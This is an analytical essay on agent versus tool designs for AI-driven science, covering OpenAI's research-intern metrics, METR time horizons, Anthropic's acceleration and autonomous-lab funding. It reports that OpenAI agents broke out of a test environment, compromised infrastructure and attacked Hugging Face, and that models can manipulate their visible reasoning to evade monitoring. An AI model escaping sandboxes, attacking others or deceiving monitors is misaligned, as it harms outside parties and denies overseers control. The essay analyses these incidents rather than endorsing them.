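In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build the system with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero's main reported advance is a mathematical argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises the reasoning. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to give coordinated false answers to many separate questions. Training would never reward it for the consequences of those answers, and would penalise their inaccuracy.

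The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or larger agents that contain the predictor. The paper proposes experiments to test its assumptions.

LawZero has published a newer overview of the design, in which a neutral estimator checks the ideas of a creative generator. It has also reported that language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect when researchers disturb their internal activity. This result matters for safety but does not test whether the system can do science. LawZero (2026) announced in late July that Nvidia had donated computing power to train and evaluate core parts of Scientist AI at scale. In November, Be Giant still described the system as under construction. None of these announcements includes a scientific discovery, so the claim that a non-agentic system could match agents at research rests on the design.

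### Loops and rivals

Bengio and colleagues explain how someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent. A user asks it what an agent would do next to reach some goal, has another program do it, and puts the result into the next question. The proposed research cycle already repeats these steps, except that people do the experiments. If robots replaced the people, the result would be an autonomous laboratory.

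The objection is therefore right about the engineering. But such a laboratory would still follow a fixed rule, choosing experiments by their information gain, which would make it more like the robot scientist Eve than The AI Scientist. A loop built around a request for money or weapons would be much more dangerous. LawZero, the best-known advocate of a non-agentic system, is researching agentic extensions, apparently because it expects people to want a system that acts. It plans to have separate code that people can inspect carry out actions such as searches, with a guardrail that withholds risky answers.

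A rival could also remove the restrictions. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures cannot prevent this. They think competition between companies and between countries already favours more autonomous systems, and that only global coordination can stop the race. They hope governments will find it easier to agree on rules if a safer system offers many of the same benefits. Scientist AI is therefore weak evidence that tools will survive in an open market, though providing such evidence was never its main purpose.

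The rival would gain little from removing human approval where experiments are slow. It could gain a lot where they take seconds, or if training a model to pursue goals also makes the model a better scientist. Bengio and colleagues bet that such training doesn't, but nobody will know whether they were right until someone trains a large Scientist AI and compares it with an agent.

### When checking costs almost nothing

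The best commercial argument for tools does not depend on safety. Zitnik observes that generating and scoring many candidates has improved bounds on mathematical problems that had been open for decades, in areas where checking a candidate takes almost no resources, unlike in biomedicine.

The cost of checking matters a lot, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each candidate costs c to generate and v to check, and succeeds with probability q. The expected cost of one success is then (c + v) / q. An agent that reasons carefully and runs its own tests raises both q and c. In the invented example below, its candidates are 20 times as likely to succeed and cost 50 times as much to generate.

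| | Score-only pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to generate a candidate | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| Chance that a candidate succeeds | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Cost per success if checks are free | $100 | $250 |
| Cost per success if a check costs $1,000 | about $10 million | about $500,000 |

The pipeline wins by making a huge number of poor guesses, which works when checks are free but is ruinous when each check is a $1,000 experiment. With these numbers, the agent becomes cheaper once a check costs more than about 1.6 cents. The pipeline's advantage is fragile because it requires checks to be cheap compared with generating a candidate, and many computer simulations would be too expensive. The calculation also assumes that every attempt is independent, whereas both kinds of system learn from earlier attempts.

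The score must also be reliable. If many bad candidates score well, people have to examine the winners by hand, so checking takes up their time as well.

A buyer with a trustworthy score that is easy to compute has already settled what to study. A logistics company that wants a better packing rule, for example, can test the rule on its own orders, so it has little reason to pay for a system that might decide to study something else. Google's customers buy AlphaEvolve on roughly these terms. They write their own evaluators and rent the system to do the search.

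But the buyer also has no reason to care how the search worked. If an agent finds a better rule for the same money, the buyer can easily accept it because the score is trustworthy. Easy checking is therefore a good reason to have people keep choosing the question, but a much weaker reason to keep the fixed search rule. The pipeline will keep doing the search only as long as it is cheaper or better at it than an agent.

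Writing the evaluator also takes work, and the amount varies from problem to problem. Suppose a team with a difficult problem needs twelve weeks to write an evaluator and one week to run the search. A search that is twice as fast would shorten the project by only about 4%, which gives the team little reason to replace its pipeline. A system that wrote the evaluator in a week would shorten the project by about 85%. Even sciences with excellent automatic scores could therefore want more autonomous systems. The buyer would then have to check the evaluator, because a system that writes its own test can get a high score without solving the buyer's problem.

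## What AI developers promised about automated researchers and what they report

Companies that build language models also want to automate their own research, because they spend heavily on improving those models. In a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said it was plausible that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target.

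Both targets concern research on AI itself, which suits agents better than most sciences do because the experiments run on computers the company already controls and many produce a score automatically. A research intern that works well at OpenAI might be of little use in a chemistry laboratory, where someone has to mix the reagents and wait for the reaction. The Information reported after the livestream that an automated AI researcher had been a "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI, and that it was one reason OpenAI had concentrated on its models' coding ability.

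### How the promise became a definition

In October 2025 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described a system that could form hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results with limited supervision. An AI research intern was to be a step toward that system. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, Pachocki said the near-term goal was to prove that the intern could handle whole packages of work and reliably propose follow-on experiments. Altman warned that OpenAI might "totally fail".

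By the following spring, the main criterion had become how long a task would take a person. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) describes plans for an AI intern that could do jobs that would take a person a few days, and for a full system of many cooperating agents by 2028.

*Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September announcement, defines the intern as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would still take an experienced person a few days. The definition leaves out proposing follow-on experiments. An intern that meets it can choose its own steps and run its own tests, but a person still decides what it should find out.

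Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment. The objection is fair, although OpenAI did not invent the whole definition in September, since the part about a few days had been public for six months. A bigger problem is that OpenAI declared the target met without reporting how well its agents propose follow-on experiments, which is a large part of what distinguishes a researcher from a skilled assistant.

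The announcement also does not set a success rate that an intern would have to reach. Its figure for how often people had to step in covers tasks of four to eight hours, well short of a few days. OpenAI may have better evidence for the longer tasks, but outsiders cannot verify its claim that the agents can do them.

OpenAI's 2028 target is an automated researcher, which Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. To meet this target, the company would have to hand over to the system the decisions that OpenAI's definition of an intern leaves to people.

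### What OpenAI's measurements can show

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so a researcher who keeps four agents busy for a little over six hours each reaches 3.1, whether or not the agents accomplish anything. Kahn presented the figure as more than three days of research output for each human day. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, replied that it measures running time, not discoveries or productivity. Popular AI is right, but the figure still reflects a real change in how people work. Until June, OpenAI's research agents together had run for fewer hours than the staff worked.

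The spending figures are better evidence of demand. In August the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. OpenAI published new figures in November, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) puts the October median at $2,400. Over 250 working days, that would be $600,000 per person. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

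OpenAI presumably pays less than its own list prices, but it is still giving its staff computing power that it could sell to customers or use for training. It also surveyed 101 people about what the agents were worth to them. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The choice was hypothetical, so the answer is weaker evidence than the spending.

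The table sets the October figures beside earlier ones. The success rates count only tasks that an agent finished without anyone stepping in.

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |
| Median agent use per researcher per day | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
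| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% (March) | 35% |

The success rates come closest to measuring useful work, but they may rise even if the agents stay the same. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. For example, if an agent completes 60% of routine repairs and 20% of new designs, its overall success rate rises from 30% to 50% when repairs go from a quarter of its tasks to three quarters.

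For the September figures, OpenAI used another AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. This probably excludes much open-ended research, where it can take weeks to learn whether an idea was any good, so the success rates are most informative about work with a clear endpoint.

In the six months before the September announcement, a person intervened at least once to correct or redirect the agent in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A researcher who spends twenty minutes rescuing a six-hour job still saves most of a day, but has to be available and notice the mistake. If four agents each need one correction every two hours, their supervisor will have to step in every half hour on average. This is a new version of the delay in Gwern's economic argument, in which people no longer approve each step but their attention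 still limits how many agents they can use well.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using categories from the research organisation Epoch AI that range from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share.

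That last result is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI measured how much text the agents produced. A decision to abandon a line of research may take one sentence, while the code for testing it may take thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents made every decision. OpenAI's own account is more direct evidence that people still choose the research priorities and which ideas to pursue, and decide on scaling, pausing and releasing systems.

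Interviews with OpenAI's researchers in the November update broadly support this account. The researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", and they credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence that people's advantage in ideas would last.

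The agents also performed unevenly on ordinary engineering tasks. Udinmwen reports that they succeeded 79% of the time at checking training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex code for running finished models. A manager who knew only the average success rate would probably delegate the wrong tasks.

OpenAI's evidence about research activity is mixed. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company also had far more computing power than in 2025, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. The decline in requests for human help is more convincing, because people had little reason to stop asking colleagues unless the agents were giving them answers. Researchers posted less in one of the main technical support channels, apparently without moving their questions to another human-run channel. Attendance also fell at several teams' troubleshooting office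 hours, and one team stopped holding them.

OpenAI's researchers have clearly moved quickly toward agents. It is harder to tell from these figures whether competition forced them to, because OpenAI did not compare its agents with score-only pipelines on the same problems and budget.

### Longer tasks on a benchmark

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress from outside the companies. Its best-known measure is the time horizon. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then gives the same tasks to an agent and fits a curve for the chance of success. In its simplest form, the curve is

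P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × (ln t − ln h)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon can be much shorter. If β were 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 20 hours would have an 80% horizon of about two hours.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns against reading the horizon as the time an agent can work alone, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results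 on the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizons METR measures for AI models are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks.

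Models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. In one test described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Success is easy to reward when software can check the answer, but hard when it is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

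These results are stronger evidence of OpenAI's progress toward an intern than of the feasibility of its plans for 2028. A long time horizon on checkable tasks is promising for agents scored by an evaluator. But a system that sets its own questions also has to recognise good ones, and METR's evaluation-design test suggests that models were still poor at a similar skill.

Even on defined tasks, agents do much worse inside OpenAI than on METR's benchmark. The best public models METR tested succeed half the time on tasks that take people 27 hours, while OpenAI's agents finished slightly under half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. Part of this roughly tenfold difference in length comes from how the tasks are set up. METR's tasks are self-contained, and its contractors start with little background, so a job that takes them a day might take an experienced employee much less time. OpenAI's agents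 have to deal with old code and unstated preferences, and the company's October figures count a task as a success only if nobody helped.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is much larger at a higher standard of reliability. Naam estimates that, at 80% success, benchmark-based horizons are 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the one in Google's. But those benchmark horizons are also estimates, which Naam derived from scores on a broader index of AI capability. The 80% standard is also very sensitive to bad requests. If a quarter of the tasks that researchers delegate are impossible as stated, no agent could succeed 80% of the time at any length, so even a very able agent would have an 80% horizon of zero.

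Errors in the benchmark could also account for part of the gap. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's contractors were systematically faster or slower than typical people. An error of that size would leave most of a tenfold gap unexplained.

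*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that for tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes, difficulty for an AI hardly rises with length. Moving from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This means some of the early progress on METR's chart was easy to achieve. The recent gains are harder to dismiss because they are on longer tasks, where difficulty does rise steadily with length.

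### Other developers and other sciences

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses its models in much the same way. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. To calculate the percentage, Anthropic weights each task by the time a person would need for it and relies partly on ratings that Claude produced. Using Claude's ratings raises the same objection as OpenAI's grading of its own target, with the added problem that Claude helped assess its own work.

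In an outside check in November, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes this as a sign that AI may soon drive its own improvement with little human help, which is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Mowshowitz also stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But METR had no comparison group of researchers working without AI, and Anthropic's progress could have sped up for other reasons, such as more computing power.

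Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

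Anthropic's stated reason is also some evidence about competition. If Anthropic meant what it said, it believes that rivals would gain from knowing how its research has sped up. Engadget notes that Anthropic has also called on the industry to slow down, so that AI does not develop its own successor. Anthropic keeps accelerating in the meantime, as Gwern's argument predicts. But it would also make sense for Anthropic to do this if agents were useful and it had no rivals, so the argument needs more support.

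OpenAI describes its aims for other sciences more modestly. In OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026), Kevin Weil, who leads its science programme, says researchers are using its systems to make progress on open problems, interpret complex data and speed up experimental work. In this description, the scientist remains in charge. Altman predicted in 2025 that OpenAI's systems would make small discoveries in 2026 and might make big ones by 2028, but that could happen whether scientists or the systems choose the questions.

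The difference makes commercial sense, because in AI research OpenAI owns the computers, writes the code and benefits directly from the result. In biology it mostly supplies a model to someone else's laboratory, which has its own equipment, priorities and responsibility for safety. A hospital, for example, is unlikely to let a software supplier's agent decide which trial to run next.

Google is pursuing both designs at once. It sells AlphaEvolve, a score-only pipeline, as a cloud service, so it evidently sees a market for score-only search. It also gives longer tasks to AI inside the company, and Naam's comparison uses Google's own figures on how well its AI does real work there.

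Putting a product on sale shows that the seller expects customers, but not that it has many. Still, a company with access to some of the best models in the world had little reason to launch a service in 2026 that works only when results can be scored if it thought agents would soon make that design worthless. Agents and score-only services also suit different buyers. For example, an AI company whose training run has just failed for unknown reasons has nothing for AlphaEvolve to score.

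### What autonomy cost in July and August

An agent that can run code can also damage the systems it runs on, or systems that belong to others. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised some of the company's research infrastructure, and some broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. After these incidents, OpenAI had to restrict the work that its plans depend on.

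On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down its service for running containers, the isolated software environments its models use during reinforcement learning. It later restored the service with significant new restrictions. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the remaining computing for experiments with Astra-class models went to testing the new safety and security measures.

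On August 7, after early evidence that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities, a second restriction limited researchers to using it in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall.

Those percentages imply that total computing use fell by only about 2%. If Astra-class models had been using 100 units of computing, they lost about 59 and other models gained about 50. That gain was a 17.2% rise, so the other models had been using about 290 units, and the total fell from roughly 390 units to 380. OpenAI concludes that researchers will find another use for computing power when new controls block the first one.

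The July measures slowed the work and the August ones mostly redirected it, probably because of what each restriction covered. Many teams depended on the container service, so shutting it down left them without an alternative. The August rules applied to one class of model, so researchers could switch to another. Switching probably still had a drawback, because an experiment on a weaker model may not answer a team's question about Astra.

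The computing stayed within reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's figures don't show that it was redirected toward score-only pipelines. Researchers used agents more between mid-August and October, as agent running time rose from 3.1 to 5.7 workdays per human workday and median spending roughly quadrupled. In the announcement that described the pause, OpenAI also repeated its March 2028 target and said it was making strong progress.

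Two weeks is also short compared with the pace of improvement. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a complete two-week halt would leave them about 9% shorter than without it, and OpenAI's pause was far from complete. A developer that expects gains of this size can tolerate an occasional pause. This assessment would look different if it included the harm to outside companies, which OpenAI's computing figures leave out.

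Score-only pipelines would avoid much of this risk. Their candidate programs still need isolation because they can contain harmful code, but the model cannot explore a network, notice an opening and try again with what it has learned. A cautious buyer therefore has a reason to choose a pipeline even if an agent would find slightly better answers. Pipelines are less useful to OpenAI, which wants a system that can investigate failed experiments and design new ones, and cannot write an evaluator for all of that in advance.

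In an essay that Kahn describes, Pachocki wrote that general AI progress would be increasingly limited by how confident developers are in their monitoring, because they are losing one of their main ways to check on agents. Developers read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but advanced models can now manipulate that text or complete some complex tasks without writing any. If supervisors can no longer tell what an agent is doing, they have to give it fewer permissions or accept more risk.

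Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers agree on shared safety standards, and wants outside bodies to enforce the rules that companies now set for themselves. But Pachocki also thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences, which gives each company a reason to cut its own pause short. Judging by the August figures, limiting one model or company may also just move the work to another, so a rule meant to slow the shift to agents would have to cover the substitutes too.

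## Funding for autonomous laboratories and the backlog of untested ideas

In chemistry, biology and materials science, unlike in OpenAI's research on AI, agents can't run experiments until somebody pays for a laboratory. Since early 2025, investors have put about $1.1 billion into four startups that aim to automate more laboratory work with software and robots. They have put another $1.85 billion into two companies whose agents so far work mainly on AI itself.

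### Money paid and money discussed

Lila Sciences has raised the most of the four. The biotechnology firm Flagship Pioneering started it in 2023, and it emerged from secrecy in March 2025 with a $200 million seed round. Its Series A followed in two parts. Bloomberg's *Investors Bet $235 Million on Bringing AI to Scientific Research* (2025) reported the first part in September, at a valuation of about $1.23 billion. A month later, Nvidia's venture arm and others added $115 million, raising the valuation above $1.3 billion, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing* (2025). Lila Sciences' *Announcing Lila’s $350M Series A and Incredible Partners on Our Mission* (2025) puts the total raised at $550 million.

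Lila Sciences was discussing a much larger round in June 2026. Bloomberg's *Lila Sciences Said in Talks for Funds at $8.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) cited unnamed people who said Lila hoped to raise about $2 billion, with Nvidia and California's public employee pension fund as the main investors. Lila declined to comment, and Sacra's *Lila Sciences* notes that the terms were not final.

Periodic Labs shows why reported talks should be counted separately from completed rounds. In early September 2025 Fortune (2025) put its seed round at $200 million, but the company announced $300 million at the end of the month. According to Maini's *Periodic Labs*, the round valued the company at $1.3 billion, and by March 2026 it was reportedly seeking another $500 million at a $7 billion valuation. A later gentic.news article put the valuation at $7.5 billion in its headline but described a deal still in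 advanced talks. In mid-June Maini still had no confirmation that the round had closed.

The funding under discussion in the Lila and Periodic talks totals $2.5 billion, more than twice what all four laboratory startups have raised in closed rounds. Counting that money as already invested would roughly triple the total.

The other two laboratory startups are smaller. Radical AI, which runs materials laboratories at the Brooklyn Navy Yard, raised $55 million in July 2025. Warp Sciences launched in October 2026 with $215 million at a valuation of $865 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*).

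On December 2, Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that Discovery Loop had raised $1.2 billion, more than the four of them combined. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, had founded the company in August with three Google colleagues. It did not disclose its valuation. Recursive Superintelligence, which wants AI to improve its own code, has raised $650 million at a $4.65 billion valuation, according to *Recursive Superintelligence*, an article by GV, one of its lead investors.

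### What the systems decide

All six companies talk about automating research, but they would leave different decisions to people.

Lila Sciences describes the most autonomous laboratory. According to its *Welcoming New Partners in Our Mission to Build Scientific Superintelligence* (2025), the company's models generate hypotheses, design and run experiments, and use the results to plan the next ones. The company said it had reached hundreds of thousands of AI-driven experiments and thousands of discoveries by September 2025, but it did not define a discovery or say how often its scientists overruled the software.

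Lila also sells this service to customers who bring their own problems. In December 2026, Amazon committed up to $100 million to a programme that pairs its researchers with Lila's laboratories to look for coolants, fuels, packaging and quantum materials, according to Newsroom America. Amazon has therefore already chosen what to look for, and the software can at most determine how to search.

Periodic's founders chose to look for a superconductor (a material that carries current without resistance) that works at a higher temperature than any known today. Under the plan Maini describes, a model reads the literature and runs quantum-mechanical simulations to narrow down the candidates. The laboratory then makes the most promising ones by mixing powders and heating them until they react, measures the results, and uses them to train the model further. If simulation and experiment disagree, the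 experimental result takes precedence. Periodic started with powders because the work is easy to automate. Cubuk, one of the founders, says it takes about as much dexterity as the coffee-making robots in airports have.

Fedus, the other founder, calls the experiment the agents' "reward function". The temperature at which a material starts to superconduct is a number, so in principle the same furnace could serve as the evaluator for a score-only pipeline in which a fixed rule chooses each recipe, but Periodic is betting that a model will choose better. The highest such temperature the founders cite at ordinary pressure is around 135 kelvin (about −138 °C).

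Periodic's product for customers sounds less autonomous than its laboratory. The company wants to sell an "intelligence layer" that helps industrial researchers read, calculate and experiment faster. If those researchers still choose the experiments, the product will be a proposal tool, even though Periodic trained it in an autonomous laboratory.

Radical AI also combines prediction, computer screening and robotic laboratories. The US Air Force gave it a contract to speed up the search for alloys for hypersonic flight, so here too the customer chose the research problem.

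Warp's plans involve the least scientific autonomy. Once drug researchers have found a promising molecule, they often make hundreds or thousands of versions of it to find one that works better or has fewer side effects. Drug companies have long sent this work to Chinese contractors such as WuXi AppTec, and Warp wants to do it in an automated American laboratory. Stanciuc reports that Warp will not discover drugs itself. Its customers choose the disease and the starting molecule before they send it a job.

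Warp will have an autonomous laboratory with a very narrow task if its software picks which version of a molecule to make next, and will be a fast contractor that uses robots if the customer sends a list. Either way, the orders could come from a chemist, a fixed search rule or an agent, so Warp could do well whichever of them turns out to be best at choosing molecules.

Discovery Loop does not yet have such a laboratory. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*, reports that the company's agents will start with its own machine-learning work, with better medicines and cheaper solar energy as later targets. Radical Ventures, which co-led the round, describes systems that propose hypotheses, test them and analyse the results "all without human intervention". Dean's announcement describes a different, less autonomous product, with systems that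 "enable researchers and engineers" to solve harder problems.

Dean also reports more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which agents worked on the company's models and infrastructure. Like OpenAI's agent-workdays, this number measures activity, and Dean gives no success rate or benchmark. The claim that staff are at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere is based on "various metrics" that Dean does not name.

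### More ideas than anyone can test

These companies are betting that science has too few experiments, and a survey offers some support for this. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about their work with AI. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

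Testing capacity becomes more valuable when AI makes ideas easier to generate. If a laboratory can test eight hypotheses a month but its scientists propose only six, doubling its capacity would produce no additional results. If AI raises the number of hypotheses to 20 a month, the backlog grows by 12 a month, and doubling capacity would let the laboratory test eight more each month.

A laboratory can find more right ideas by choosing its tests better as well as by running more of them. Suppose it has 20 untested ideas, two of which are right. Testing eight at random will find 0.8 of the right ideas on average, and testing 16 will find 1.6. A prediction tool with an 80% chance of ranking each right idea among the top eight would also find 1.6 on average, without adding robots. A growing backlog therefore helps companies that sell predictions as well as those that build laboratories. It is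 weak evidence for autonomy, since people could choose all the hypotheses in either case.

The survey also counts hypotheses without assessing their value. If AI has mostly added ideas that an experienced scientist would never bother to test, a longer list does little harm. The 41% are also describing their own backlogs, some of which may have grown for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a broken instrument or a lost grant.

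Faster testing also yields less than it seems to when results are noisy, as Zitnik says they are in biomedicine. Halving the random error in an average takes four times as many measurements, so a laboratory that quadruples its output might use the whole gain to answer the same questions twice as precisely, which may well be worth doing but would not shorten the backlog.

### Public money

Governments are also paying for laboratories, though often for parts that would be useful whether people or AI chose the experiments. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. The order required the US Department of Energy to build a shared AI platform for science from its supercomputers and data, and to review which federal laboratories could support AI-directed robotic experiments.

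One of its grants went to researchers at Carnegie Mellon University (2026), who will develop AI tools that let autonomous laboratories work together as a single system. In such a system, a laboratory that makes alloys could send its samples to another that has a rare microscope, and neither would need to repeat the other's failures. But a person or a fixed rule could also direct the network, so the grant is better evidence of demand for robots and shared data than of a preference for agents.

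A larger effort at Biohub, a nonprofit research organisation, also aims to provide shared data. Constantin (2026), in *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push*, reports that Biohub and its backers, including the US government, are putting $1.8 billion into open biological data for AI. That is more than the four laboratory startups have raised combined. Open data would help an agent plan its experiments, but they would help a prediction tool at least as much and make a startup's private data less of an advantage. Alex Rives of Biohub acknowledged the tension, saying that commercial players need "some incentive".

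Britain has funded autonomy more directly, but with far less money. Early in 2026 its Advanced Research and Invention Agency chose 12 projects to build "AI scientists", systems that form hypotheses, design and run experiments, and analyse the results. Each project received around £500,000 for nine months' work, so the whole programme cost about £6 million. That is a small fraction of what Lila, which received one of the 12 awards, raised in its seed round. The short deadline makes the programme a useful test because the teams have to show new findings quickly.

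The European Commission's main effort is RAISE, a pilot it launched in November 2025 with €107 million. RAISE pools computing power, data and talent for scientists who use AI, and autonomous laboratories are only one possible use. China's State Council put science first among the areas in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. The plan calls for scientific AI models, smarter research facilities and shared datasets, which would suit both tools and agents.

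### Companies that sell designs and predictions

Companies that sell designs or predictions are still raising large sums, which suggests that investors are not abandoning tools. In May 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that came out of Google DeepMind, was in advanced talks to raise more than $2 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs to Raise $2 Billion in Funding* (2026). It went on to raise $5 billion, according to Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn to advance drug pipeline*. In July, Chai Discovery, which designs antibodies, raised $400 million, according to Dotson (2026) in *Chai Discovery nabs $400M Series C as AI-designed antibodies reach Big Pharma*.

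Smaller companies have raised money too. Vinci, whose software simulates heat and other physics for chip designers, raised $250 million at a $1.5 billion valuation in a round led by Advent, Temasek and Xora (Dina, 2026). Orbital Industries, which designs materials and sells its first products to data centres, raised $50 million in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026). CuspAI, another materials company, raised $100 million in September 2025. It was later reported to be raising a $400 million round (Deutscher, 2026), which the table leaves out because it had not closed. The table covers prominent rounds from 2025 and 2026, not the whole market.

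| Laboratories and agents | Closed rounds | Design and prediction | Closed rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | Isomorphic Labs | $5 billion |
| Recursive Superintelligence | $650 million | Chai Discovery | $400 million |
| Lila Sciences | $550 million | Vinci | $250 million |
| Periodic Labs | $300 million | CuspAI | $100 million |
| Warp Sciences | $215 million | Orbital Industries | $50 million |
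| Radical AI | $55 million | Astromech | $20 million |
| | | Biomatter | $18 million |
| **Total** | **$2.97 billion** | **Total** | **$5.84 billion** |

The design and prediction companies have raised almost twice as much as the laboratory and agent companies, but nearly all of the difference comes from Isomorphic. Without the largest company in each column, laboratories and agents have raised $1.77 billion, and design and prediction about $840 million. The right-hand column also omits some money, including a round that Isomorphic raised in 2025 and whatever Chai raised before July 2026. The only safe conclusion is that investors are backing both groups.

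The columns also overlap more than they appear to. Isomorphic develops its own drugs, so part of its $5 billion will presumably pay for laboratory work and clinical trials. Biomatter is a Lithuanian company that designs enzymes, and its customers include AstraZeneca, BASF and Sanofi. *Lithuania’s Biomatter raises $18M for AI enzyme design and a US push* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company plans to open a laboratory in 2027. Companies that sell designs are evidently short of experiments too. Several of them will probably come to own robots but never let an agent choose the research.

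### What investors are paying for

An investor can have good reason to back a company without believing that agents are better than tools, or even that the company will probably succeed. Suppose a fund is considering buying into Periodic at its reported $7 billion valuation, and thinks the company would be worth $100 billion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. Ignoring the years of waiting and any new shares Periodic sells later, the fund would break even at a 7% chance of success. A fund that put the chance at 10% should invest, even though it would expect Periodic to fail.

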